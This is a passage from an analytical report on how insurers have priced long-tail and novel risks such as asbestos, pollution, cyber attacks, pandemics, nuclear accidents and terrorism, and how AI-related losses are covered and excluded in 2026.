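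They had reasons for this assumption. In 1980, ANI could lose at most $460 million from one accident, and foreign reinsurers would have paid half. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of a year's profits for the insurers in the study, and less than 1% of their net worth. Ordinary swings in the insurance market had recently cut many insurers' profits by 40 to 50% within two years. In their 1979 annual reports, ANI's members generally gave Three Mile Island little or no attention.

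This is a good argument that insurers could afford the loss, but an insurer that doesn't trust its estimate of the probability may add a loading even to a risk it can easily afford. In experiments by Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and others, actuaries and underwriters pricing hypothetical risks generally wanted higher premiums when the probability was uncertain. Because the prices were hypothetical, the experiments don't show how large a loading would survive competition, but they make it unlikely that ANI's premiums contained none.

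If insurers charged twice what they expected to pay in claims, they believed the chance was 1 in 800. If they charged five times expected claims, they believed it was 1 in 2,000. To agree with the government's figure of 1 in 20,000, they would have had to charge fifty times expected claims, and it is hard to believe they did. A loading therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, but it could easily account for a factor of two or three.

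ANI's expense figures suggest that its premiums included some margin. Chernick and colleagues deducted 30% of premiums for expenses, including 7.5% for catastrophes and 2.5% for profit and contingencies, while the property programme's recorded expenses had been only 16.5%. Their deduction had therefore already removed some of any loading. They admitted that the size of any further charge was an "imponderable".

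Nuclear Mutual was owned by the power companies, so it had no outside shareholders who wanted extra payment for bearing an uncertain risk. If ANI had added a large loading, Nuclear Mutual should have been much cheaper. Before adjustments, its premium implied a risk of 1 in 426, in the middle of ANI's range for the same kind of cover. This is some evidence against a large loading at ANI. But Nuclear Mutual returned unused premiums to its members, so a high price cost them little, and it may have followed ANI's prices.

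The way ANI rates individual reactors is better evidence that it understands the risk. Trout reports that ANI inspects each site and can add a surcharge based on the site's engineering rating. These ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. A general fear of nuclear power would not produce these correlations. However, in the 1970s ANI's liability premiums depended mainly on a reactor's size and on the people and property nearby, which determine how much an accident would cost but not how likely it is. An insurer can also rank reactors correctly while overestimating or underestimating the danger of all of them.

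The premiums also contain little information about the worst accidents. According to Trout, ANI's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not substantially higher than it was in 1957. Any judgment of nuclear insurance's profits has to account for these policy limits, which have always protected the insurers from catastrophic losses.

### Terrorism before September 2001

Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism implicitly and charged no separate premium for it, so there is no premium from which to infer their estimate of the risk. According to Trout, American insurers had not reacted much to earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere, even though these had caused losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

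The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event and about 40% of the total damage of roughly $80 billion. Trout concludes that insurers entirely failed to foresee the risk, but this is true only of the attacks' scale. Insurers knew that terrorists attacked commercial buildings, had paid for damage from earlier attacks, and had chosen to keep covering the hazard without charging for it.

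That choice may have seemed reasonable because the average cost was low. If terrorists caused $500 million of insured damage once every five years, the industry would need $100 million a year to pay for it. A $32.5 billion attack once a century would add $325 million a year, still modest when spread across every commercial policy in the country. But insurers had to pay the $32.5 billion after a single morning's attacks, and they had not collected premiums or held capital to cover it.

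### Whether later prices were too high

After the September 11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it. Trout gives the example of O'Hare Airport in Chicago, where the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

We can infer little about the probability of an attack from an increase of this size unless we know the starting price. If insurers had charged nothing for terrorism, the earlier premium presumably covered other hazards, and any charge for terrorism would look very large by comparison. Suppose an airport had paid 0.01% of its coverage limit before the attacks and 2.75% afterwards. If the expected loss ratio was 60% and any loss would be total, the new price implies a yearly probability of about 1.7%, or one loss every 61 years. That would be a high estimate for one airport, but it was not clearly unreasonable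 in the months after September 2001.

Part of the increase reflected the capital insurers had lost, rather than the chance of another attack. Trout notes that insurers also raised prices and cut cover for risks other than terrorism. The attacks had not made warehouse fires more likely, so the extra charge for fire insurance reflected a shortage of capital. Terrorism cover must have included a similar charge, and probably a larger one, because a single attack could require an insurer to pay the full limits of several policies at once.

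In the example above, suppose the airport has a limit of $100 million and pays $2.75 million a year. If the insurer thinks the yearly chance of a total loss is 0.5%, it expects to pay $500,000 a year in claims. The other $2.25 million covers expenses, scarce capital and uncertainty. An observer who assumed a normal loss ratio of 60% would infer a yearly chance of 1.65%, more than three times the insurer's estimate.

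The United States has not had a comparable attack since 2001, but this does not prove that insurers overcharged. If such an attack had a 2% chance each year, the country would still have about a 60% chance of going 25 years without one. Governments also tightened security at airports and other likely targets, so the risk may have been higher in late 2001 than a few years later. An insurer might therefore have been right to charge a high price one year and a lower price the next.

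Government support makes later prices even harder to interpret. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the federal government to paying part of very large losses without charging insurers a premium in advance. A lower price after 2002 could mean that insurers thought an attack less likely, or only that taxpayers had taken over part of the cost. In France, regulators set rates nationally, so prices there provide no independent estimate of the risk.

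Insurers did begin to price terrorism risk. Companies now sell models of terrorism losses, and Trout cites evidence that premiums vary by industry, at least where regulators do not set them. According to Trout, underwriters say they are very uncertain about the models but think they are better than nothing. A model can estimate the damage from a bomb of a given size outside a given building much more reliably than how often such attacks will happen.

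## What the cases share and where they differ

In every case so far, someone in the insurance business knew about the hazard before the large losses came. The table shows who knew and whether that knowledge affected the price. "Charge" means the part of the premium meant for that hazard, where it can be identified.

| Case | Who knew beforehand | Did policies name the hazard? | Charge | First estimate, then later figure | What insurers misjudged | Time to correct |
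|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos under liability policies | Life insurers by 1918, doctors by the 1930s | No | None identifiable | $40 billion (1994), $100 billion (2025) | Mostly the law and the wording, then the number of claimants | 20 years for new policies (1966 to 1986), impossible for old ones |
| Pollution clean-up | Policy drafters, who excluded some pollution in 1973 | Only to exclude part of it | None identifiable | $255 billion (1994), $46 billion (2025) | The law, then the number and cost of sites | Six years for new policies (1980 to 1986) |
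| NotPetya under property policies | Property underwriters by 2016 | Rarely | Usually none | $2.7 billion, just under $3.3 billion | The hazard and the accumulation | Two and a half to four years at Lloyd's |
| Ransomware under cyber policies | Cyber insurers | Yes | Average premium of $690 for all cyber risks (2020) | Loss ratio of 35% (2018), 67% (2020) | The hazard | About two renewals |
| Pandemic closures | US policy drafters by 2006, Lloyd's by 2008 | Some covered infectious disease, many excluded viruses | None for a national closure | $11–140 billion for US and British claims of all kinds, $20–40 billion for business interruption worldwide | The wording and the accumulation | Disputes over British policies continued in 2024 |
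| Pandemic deaths under life policies | Life insurers | Policies covered death from almost any cause | Part of the ordinary premium | 500,000 US deaths in the standard scenario, over 1 million by 2022 | The number of deaths | Little correction needed |
| Nuclear accidents | Insurers and engineers | Yes | $1–1.75 million per reactor for property cover (1981) | One accident in 400 reactor-years (1981), none in at least 3,150 US reactor-years since | Possibly nothing in 1981, but the risk later fell | Unclear |
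| Terrorism before 2001 | Insurers that had paid for earlier attacks | No | None | No estimate, then $32.5 billion | The scale and the accumulation | Months |

The two estimates for pandemic closures cover different claims, so the second does not correct the first.

The column on what insurers misjudged is partly a matter of opinion, because the errors are hard to separate. For asbestos, Insurance Times considers the continuous trigger the biggest cause of higher claims costs. Lucosky Brookman (2026), a law firm, emphasises the belief in the early 1970s that claims would stay within a few industries such as shipbuilding and heavy construction. Both can be right, since each error made the other more expensive. Extra claimants would have cost an insurer little once earlier claims had used up a single year's limit, but the continuous trigger let claimants draw on the limits of many years.

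### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout divides the cases by whether insurers had considered the risk beforehand. "Known unknowns" are risks that insurers recognise but cannot quantify, such as nuclear accidents, pandemic deaths under life policies, and cyber insurance. Trout concludes that insurers price these fairly well. "Unknown unknowns" are risks that insurers never considered, such as the attacks of 2001 and the pandemic closures, and these caused ruinous losses. Trout adds that governments and markets did not foresee the attacks or the long lockdowns either.

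Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if people believed that insurers can price an unfamiliar risk once they recognise it. Trout says the company did not fund the research, and credits the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Centre for the Governance of AI with supporting it.

We should test Trout's thesis by using records from before the losses to tell the two kinds of risk apart. If we treated a ruinous loss as evidence that insurers had never considered the risk, no case could count against the thesis. Several of the earlier records do count against it, because insurers mispriced risks that were known unknowns by any ordinary standard. Life insurers were turning away asbestos workers by 1918. ISO had written its virus exclusion fourteen years before Covid-19, though not every insurer adopted it. Property underwriters had acknowledged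 the danger of silent cyber cover by 2016.

Trout could reply that the people who set the prices had not considered the risk, even if someone else in the industry had. That is plausible for asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s, and for pandemics, which property underwriters seem to have left to life insurers. It does not hold for NotPetya, because property underwriters recognised the risk themselves and still generally charged nothing for it.

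Insurers also mispriced some risks they knew about. British disease clauses explicitly covered notifiable disease, but the insurers appear to have imagined one restaurant closing at a time. Cyber insurers knew about ransomware and still charged too little in 2020.

Trout's evidence of success is also weaker than it looks. Part of the evidence is that from 2015 to 2017, only about 5% of the specialist insurers that sell the largest and most complex cyber policies had loss ratios above 100%, and even theirs rarely exceeded 130%. But those years came before the ransomware surge and included no cyber catastrophe under these policies, so the figures mainly show that insurers could price ordinary claims in a quiet period.

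The evidence better supports a narrower version of the thesis. Trout argues that "merely elevating a risk category into conscious consideration" improves pricing, even when the models are very uncertain. The cyber market supports this, although recognition was not the only thing that helped. Insurers also had a separate premium for cyber risk, recorded claims against it, and could see within a year or two that it was too low. Property insurers had no such record of their cyber losses.

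### Whether anyone could have predicted the law

Liability insurers had to predict what courts and legislatures would do. In *The Liability Revolution That No One Saw Coming* (2025), Kenneth Abraham discusses three changes in American law and argues that nobody predicted them correctly. John Goldberg, another scholar of tort law, summarised and responded to the article in March 2026 on Jotwell, where legal scholars review new work.

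Two of the three developments raised insurers' costs. Mass tort litigation, in which many people in different places sue over the same kind of injury, emerged in the 1970s. By then, workers and consumers had spent decades in contact with toxic products, and plaintiffs' lawyers were learning to coordinate large numbers of suits. Insurers then faced a surge of claims under old policies. Abraham attributes this surge mainly to the Superfund law of 1980.

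The third development went the other way. From about 1915, courts and legislatures had steadily widened liability for accidents. In 1980 California's Supreme Court went further by allowing people harmed by the drug DES to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Many lawyers expected more rulings of this kind, but the expansion largely stopped there. An insurer that had priced for the trend to continue might well have overcharged.

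Abraham mostly does not blame the people involved. He thinks the clues were meagre, lawyers are trained to deal with concrete problems, and many of the changes came separately in each state.

Goldberg replies that we cannot judge this until we specify what insurers were supposed to predict. The prediction could be that Congress would impose some kind of liability for toxic waste sites. It could be that the liability would be strict, cover past dumping, and make each company liable for the whole cost. Or it could be that the total cost would reach tens of billions of dollars.

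Some of these predictions are much harder than others. Suppose a lawyer in 1970 saw a 50% chance that Congress would pass a federal clean-up law, a 20% chance that such a law would apply to past dumping, and a 20% chance that it would then make each company liable for the full clean-up cost. The first estimate would have been quite good, but together the three imply only a 2% chance (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) of the law that Congress passed, and a premium based on that figure would have been far too low.

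Goldberg finds signs of mass torts even before 1960. A 1954 article in the *Yale Law Journal* discussed procedures for "mass tort" litigation. Leading scholars already thought that the main purpose of tort law was to spread losses and help injured people recover, and plaintiffs' lawyers were organising to win more for larger groups of victims. But Goldberg doubts that anyone in 1960 could have envisioned today's mass litigation, in which lawyers strike bargains with little involvement from judges. He also questions whether the expansion of liability ended in 1980, since very large injury suits continue and some courts have found new grounds for them.

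Goldberg has the stronger argument, because although nobody foresaw the details of the legal changes, someone probably foresaw their general direction. The details determine an insurer's costs, though, so a policy that depended less on forecasts would have been better protection. A cap on total payments, or a deadline for making claims, reduces what the insurer can lose from almost any change in the law. ISO introduced both in 1986, and drafters could have done so twenty years earlier without predicting Borel or Superfund.

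Abraham also proposes multi-year policies, which would force insurers to think about where the law is heading. These would probably not have helped with asbestos. A five-year policy sold in 1960 would have ended in 1965, eight years before the Borel decision, so the insurer would have had little more reason to anticipate the decision than if it had sold a one-year policy. It also would have been unable to change its terms during those five years.

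### Why some pricing mistakes last longer

Yearly renewal lets an insurer correct a wrong price only after claims have exposed the error. Suppose an insurer needs $10 million a year for claims but collects only $5 million. In short-tail business the claims arrive within months, so after two years the insurer has lost $10 million and can raise its price. If the claims take twenty years to appear, the insurer will have sold twenty years of underpriced cover, and under occurrence policies it must cover the full $100 million shortfall. It cannot easily recover that money from later customers, because a competitor with no old policies can charge less.

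Long-tail hazards also encourage insurers to sell more mispriced cover, because claims take years to arrive. Trout writes that insurers often enter a new market by offering small limits without much modelling and waiting for claims data. This is sensible for data breaches, but an insurer that had tried it with asbestos in 1950 would have seen almost no claims for two decades and might have concluded that it could safely sell more.

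Short-tail insurers have the same problem when losses are rare. Their policies renewed every year, yet they did not charge for terrorism risk until after the attacks of 2001, when yearly renewal let them reprice quickly.

Uncertainty about policy wording can also outlast several renewals. After NotPetya, an insurer that kept a war exclusion like the one in Merck's policies would have sold about six more years of cover before the appeals court ruled on the wording. A sudden event can therefore leave insurers unsure for years what their policies cover, even when the damage is known on the first day.

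### Feared risks that produced few claims

People remember asbestos because it cost so much. They are less likely to remember a risk that worried insurers but led to only small losses, so a list of famous failures makes undercharging look more common than it was.

Electromagnetic fields, which surround power lines and anything else that carries an electric current, are a good example. In the 1990s many people suspected that they caused disease, especially in children. A Mondaq commentary on an English judgment of October 1995 called them a "current favourite" among people predicting the next liability explosion. London underwriters regarded them as a ticking bomb, according to *Stipendiatresa till England*, a report on a study visit to that market. In *EMF: Asbestos of the 21st Century?*, Jones expected claims of all types to increase significantly and urged insurers to act before the evidence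 was conclusive.

The wave of claims does not seem to have come. Some people say that electromagnetic fields make them ill, and a Spanish court accepted in 2017 that one of them could no longer work. But the insurance broker RT Specialty expects employers and local authorities to bear more of the cost than insurers (*Does Electromagnetic Hypersensitivity Present A Current Or Future Claims Risk*). If an insurer had raised every power company's premium in 1995 to cover losses on the scale of asbestos, it would have overcharged badly so far. Jones noted that reinsurers were prepared to provide cover despite the alarm.

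The year 2000 date change is harder to classify. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Trout writes that insurers took extensive action to exclude the risk and pressed customers to repair their systems. The serious failures people feared did not occur, either because the danger was exaggerated or because the repairs worked. We cannot determine which from insurers' claims, because the exclusions would have kept many losses out of their records.

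The exclusion also shows how narrowly insurers can learn. Seventeen years later, the only computer exclusion in Merck's property policies still concerned dates.

Nanomaterials, which are made of extremely small particles, are a third candidate. Times Higher Education's *Insurance industry warned of nanotechnology risks* reported a warning from Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, and raised the comparison with asbestos. Annabelle Hett, Swiss Re's risk expert, said researchers did not yet know whether the particles posed any threat. Swiss Re's 2013 list of emerging risks, *SONAR*, still included the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields. No large wave of nanomaterial claims has followed, but it is too early to call the warning wrong. If inhaled nanoparticles caused a disease as slow as mesothelioma, workers who breathed them in 2005 might not fall ill until the late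 2030s.

We cannot calculate an overall error rate from these examples, because nobody has a complete list of the new risks insurers have faced. It is also unclear what such a list should include. *Why Science Matters to Casualty Actuaries* (2016), a presentation by the liability risk modeling company Praedicat, cites more than 100,000 substances in commercial use in the United States. Scientists study about 10,000 of them, and 200 to 300 attract the most interest because they might do the greatest harm to the most people. Five serious mispricings would be 2% of 250 substances but 0.005% of 100,000.

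Even with an agreed list of risks, we would need to know what insurers charged for each one, and general policies usually don't price them separately. Overpricing leaves even less evidence because customers decline to buy, as they did with the pandemic policy of 2018. All we can say is that insurers have made errors in both directions and that the expensive errors are easier to find.

### Models of latent liability

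When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, eight insurers became insolvent. In 2017, Carrier Management predicted that three similar hurricanes in one year would cause no insolvencies, because insurers had adopted computer models of storms and used them to transfer more risk to reinsurers and investors. Liability insurers had no comparable model for hazards like asbestos. Praedicat, which grew out of work at the RAND research institute on finding "the next asbestos", has tried to build one.

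Praedicat told actuaries in 2016 that past claims do not predict this kind of loss. A customer's revenue and industry are also weak guides, since two companies in the same industry may not make or use any of the same things. Praedicat therefore starts with science. People who claim that a product made them ill need expert testimony to show that it can cause the disease. Under Daubert, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision, federal judges must exclude expert testimony that is not scientifically reliable. If software can track the scientific literature on a hazard, it may be able to forecast when the evidence will be strong enough for court.

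The model works in four stages:

1. Software searches journals for hypotheses that a substance or product causes harm, for example that talc causes ovarian cancer.
2. A statistical model forecasts how the evidence for each hypothesis will develop. Praedicat (2016) uses this forecast to set the frequency of future litigation.
3. The model estimates severity from the number of people exposed, the strength of their cases and the value of their claims.
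4. It links each hazard to the companies that make or use the product. An insurer can then add up its exposure to one hazard across all its policies.

The last stage addresses accumulation, which asbestos insurers never measured. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How to Spot Emerging Risks (Really Early)*, Praedicat co-founder Robert Reville gives the example of an insurer that finds its largest emerging exposure is to phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The insurer might refuse to cover phthalate manufacturers and require a senior review before covering companies that only use the chemicals.

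The method would probably have flagged asbestos in time. Praedicat's account of the science starts with a 1924 medical article on asbestos dust and a 1930 British report. Researchers suggested a link with cancer in 1935, described mesothelioma from asbestos exposure in 1960, and studied insulation workers in 1964, all before the Borel decision. This is an easy test, however, because Praedicat's staff already knew the outcome for asbestos when they built the system.

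The science also leaves out much of what made asbestos expensive. In 2017 Praedicat partly addressed this by releasing a model of how occurrence policies would share such a loss. But one modeller told Insurance Day that until a court tests the coverage, "we have no idea" whether it includes the harm. Verisk sells a rival system that also accounts for litigation trends.

#### How accurate the models have been

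Praedicat has made some claims that outsiders could check. Insurance Journal's *Risk Scores for Underwriters, Brokers Reveal Companies' Likelihood of Being Sued* (2021) describes a score from 0 to 100 for each of more than 100,000 companies, based on 265 emerging risks. A score below 20 means the company has less than a 1% chance of facing litigation over these risks within eight years. A score of 80 or more typically means the chance is above 25%, or that the company may already have been sued.

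If the chance of a lawsuit is the same every year, a 25% chance over eight years is about 3.5% a year, and a 1% chance is about 0.13%. If every lawsuit would exhaust a $1 million limit, an insurer expecting a loss ratio of 60% would need to charge at least $59,000 a year for the first company and no more than about $2,100 for the second. Many lawsuits fail or settle for less, so these premiums are too high, but the ratio between them shows how much an accurate score would be worth.

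The eight-year period for the 2021 scores ends in 2029. Someone could then check whether fewer than 1% of the low-scoring companies and more than 25% of the high-scoring ones had been sued. The check would have to exclude companies that were already defendants in 2021. It would also provide fewer independent tests than the number of companies suggests, because a hundred companies can be sued in one wave of litigation.

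Reville makes the stronger claim that every mass litigation that has begun since the product's launch in 2013 was in Praedicat's system beforehand. The best example is arsenic in baby food. Around 2015, scientists began to argue that heat and drought were concentrating arsenic in soil, where rice absorbs it. Praedicat warned its clients, and thousands of lawsuits followed a congressional report in 2021. Reville also lists PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, among the hazards where litigation started after the product's launch, but CIR Magazine's *Praedicat expands litigation tracker to include PFAS, toxic baby food and paraquat* reports that PFAS litigation began before the company launched in 2012.

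Even if the claim is right, it shows only that the system misses little. Many of the about 300 risks on the list may never lead to lawsuits. Reville told a conference in 2014 that "most of the hypotheses turn out not to support litigation", according to Carrier Management. An insurer that charged heavily for every risk on the list would lose business, so it needs accurate probabilities as well as a complete list.

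Lawyers can also sue before the science is mature. In late 2022 they began to file suits alleging that hair relaxers cause uterine cancer. Reville considers the research on hair relaxers probably too thin to support litigation, though the evidence on phthalates, one of their ingredients, is somewhat stronger. Praedicat was already tracking phthalates, but a model that assumes litigation follows mature science would have forecast a later date for these suits.

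Forecasts that rule something out are more informative, because they can clearly fail. Praedicat's *The Golden Age of Casualty* (2015) reported that an early version of the model found significant risk in 24 substances or products but did not project litigation risk from electromagnetic fields or carbon nanotubes. Both judgments look right so far, although eleven years is a short test for nanotubes. In 2014, Reville predicted in Carrier Management that the next wave of mass litigation would more likely involve chemicals that disrupt hormones. The hair relaxer suits fit that description, but the suits over baby food and the weedkiller glyphosate do not obviously fit it. Swiss Re had already put such chemicals on its 2013 list, so the prediction did not require Praedicat's model.

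Praedicat's later claims are harder to test. Carrier Management (2022) reported the company's forecast that pesticide litigation could cause as much as $100 billion in economic loss, but almost any smaller total would also fit that forecast. That year Praedicat also launched a model intended for pricing and reserving. Sheehan (2022) says in *Praedicat launches Nekomodel X for casualty cat risk* that the model connects 128,000 companies to the scientific literature.

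The financial data company Moody's bought Praedicat in September 2024 (Moody's, 2024), which shows that the models have commercial value. Moody's has since published one test against an insurer's real claims. *How enhanced company data improved claims risk prediction* reports that adding a customer's age, number of employees and credit risk helped predict which customers would claim and how much. Moody's calls the improvements "directional rather than absolute". The test used ordinary company data, so it provides no evidence about forecasts of the next asbestos.

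## How AI risk is insured in 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is still silent cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. Insurers have probably charged very little for this cover. A February 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla concluded that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to the trade newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. Armilla sells separate AI policies and gains if buyers distrust their existing ones, but the report's conclusion is consistent with Aon's estimate.

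Plaintiffs filed more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) between 2020 and 2025, according to a database kept by Testudo, another AI insurer, and cited in the same newsletter. Filings more than doubled in the latest year.

### Four losses and the policies that might pay

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same AI loss can look like a computer attack, a professional mistake or a crime, each of which falls under a different policy.

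*The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes a defamation suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company seeking more than $110 million. Wolf River alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries invented a lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that cancelled contracts cost it $25 million in sales in 2024. Google's insurance policies are not public, but a small company whose chatbot made up the same story about a competitor would turn to its general liability policy, which normally covers defamation under "personal and advertising injury". Older policies don't distinguish between a false statement written by an employee and one generated by software.

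Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, covers professionals against claims that their careless work harmed a client. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. If a client lost a case because of such a brief and sued for negligence, the law firm would claim on this policy. Failing to check a citation is ordinary carelessness, so the insurer would have trouble refusing to pay unless the policy excluded claims involving AI.

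The US Securities and Exchange Commission has brought cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for exaggerating their use of AI. Directors' and officers' insurance covers executives against claims over how they ran the company, including some claims by investors. The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks it may cover securities claims against a company that overstates what its AI can do. Leung and colleagues are more doubtful, because these policies normally exclude deliberate misstatements. Whether the insurer has to pay would then depend on what the executives knew, as it would for misstatements about anything else.

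In 2024, criminals used a deepfake to imitate the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup on a video call, and staff in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to them. A cyber policy might cover this fraud, since Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a summary of a CNBC report, says that such policies can cover fraud by impersonation. Some policies also pay specifically for responding to a deepfake, but Leung and colleagues note that recovering the stolen money may depend on a separate crime policy. Insurers and policyholders still dispute whether AI-generated content counts as the "direct" communication that some crime policies require.

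Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, a gap that one broker quoted by Digi24 considers among the most important in current cover. Someone physically harmed by an AI system would therefore usually have to rely on the responsible company's general liability insurance, but insurers can now remove that cover too.

### The exclusions of January 2026

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now part of Verisk, published standard forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that ISO was filing the forms in many states, with a proposed effective date of 1 January 2026. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) compares the three main forms. The last two columns of this table apply each form to a builder who used AI to calculate the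 loads on a deck that later collapsed, and to a company whose chatbot defamed a competitor.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes | Collapsed deck | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No cover | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only | Cover remains | No cover |
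| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work, as separate cover | Bodily injury and property damage | No cover | Outside this cover anyway |

All three forms use the same definition of generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a machine-based learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly includes chatbots and programs that write code, but it is less clear whether it includes the software that steers a vehicle or a warehouse robot.

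The forms exclude any injury "arising out of" generative AI, and US courts tend to read that phrase broadly. A researcher quoted in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* warns that a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job could lose cover for a claim.

No insurer has to use these forms. The law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* calls the broadest one optional, but Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk expected insurers to adopt them quickly. The best count of adoptions, reported by Rosanes, comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. By 31 July 2026, it had found generative AI exclusions in every state except Minnesota. It counted 4,078 state-level records, up from none in mid-2025,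 and 2,369 were already in force.

These records do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. An insurer that files three forms in forty states would presumably appear 120 times, and a filed form has no effect until the insurer attaches it to a policy. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's forms automatically, as is common in the industry. On the other hand, the count omits insurers outside the "admitted" market, which often take large or unusual risks and don't have to file their wording with state regulators.

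Observers also disagree about how much cover buyers have lost. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to help underwriters price AI, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, policyholders' lawyers say insurers have made limited use of AI exclusions so far. They worry more about older exclusions for data, professional services or intellectual property, which insurers could also apply to AI claims. Nobody seems to have published the share of policies renewed with an AI exclusion, which would settle the disagreement.

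ISO's forms took effect about three years after ChatGPT's release, before insurers had paid for any AI loss on the scale of NotPetya. Insurers took twenty years to make the equivalent change to the 1966 liability wording, and Lloyd's took two and a half to four years to make it for silent cyber cover.

### Broader exclusions and the resistance to them

Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W. R. Berkley filed one in late 2025 for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to aicentral, its proposed wording excludes claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. If a bank used AI to screen loan applicants and its directors were later sued over bad loans, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied even if the AI had worked properly.

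AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion but wanted the option. Insurers of architects and engineers have introduced exclusions for AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. They cite research that found error rates on legal questions of 20 to 33% for some AI tools and 58 to 88% for others. This is weak evidence about the reliability of engineering drawings.

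Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. The same competitive pressure kept cyber exclusions out of many property policies before 2017.

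Jaymin Kim, a technology specialist at Marsh, argues in the CNBC report that AI is a new way of causing familiar kinds of harm, not a separate category of risk. This describes the *Mata* case well. But when ordinary policies cover AI, insurers don't charge a separate premium for it. Vikram Desai of the consultancy Accenture instead expects AI to follow cyber insurance, with insurers excluding it from general policies and selling separate cover.

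Replacement coverage for excluded AI risks is not always available. Trades Coverage found no admitted insurer selling a separate AI policy that would restore the coverage that contractors lose to AI exclusions. By contrast, businesses could already buy cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies.

### A map of what insurers say they cover

To see which AI risks have cover, Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, such as fabricated answers, stolen training data and malicious instructions hidden in documents. They compared these with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether public documents showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, left it unclear ("silent") or took no position. They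 discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious answer when they couldn't agree. They used AI models to help find sources and check for consistency, but people made the final decisions.

| Position | Combinations | Share of those with any position |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position or not applicable | 969 | |

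The study's 52.7% figure measures the variety of cover on offer, not how much cover companies have bought, so it need not conflict with Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk is silent. The study gives a start-up's new policy as much weight as the entire market for ordinary cyber insurance, and more than half of the products it examined are AI policies.

Leung and colleagues relied on product pages and press releases because insurers rarely publish their contracts. If an advertisement mentioned "hallucination" (a model's fabricated output), they counted the risk as covered, even though the contract might contain conditions or exclusions that would block a claim. They acknowledge that this rule is an awkward fit for a study of silent cover, and treat the 52.7% as an upper limit.

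They were more cautious about exclusions. They recorded ISO's forms as excluding only three threats, because a stricter reading of the public wording supported no more, but they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. They recorded Berkley's exclusion as excluding 39 threats. If the ISO forms were also recorded as excluding 39, the total number of exclusions would rise from 91 to 127.

The list of 55 threats also makes some policies look broader than they are, because it comes from catalogues written for security engineers, who separate attacks that an insurer would treat as one kind of claim. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, appears to cover 44 of the 55.

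Many businesses depend on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of businesses. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across insurers. They consider it the only threat on their list that poses a new insurability problem, since better security can reduce many of the others and insurers have always excluded deliberate deception.

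### Policies that name AI

The table lists some products that explicitly cover AI. Most details come from Leung and colleagues, and the Munich Re limit comes from the Wall Street Journal.

| Seller and starting date | What the policy pays for | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, aiSure (2018) | An AI model's failure to perform as its seller guaranteed | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's (April 2025) | Liability for AI errors, including fabricated answers | $25 million since January 2026 |
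| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (July 2025) | Liability for failures of AI agents, after an audit against the company's own standard | $50 million |
| Coalition (December 2025) | The cost of responding to a deepfake | None given |
| Testudo, backed by Lloyd's (January 2026) | AI liability for medium-sized companies | None given |
| HSB, owned by Munich Re (March 2026) | AI liability for small businesses | None given |
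| Apollo, at Lloyd's | Harm caused by autonomous systems, including vehicles in an Uber programme | None given |

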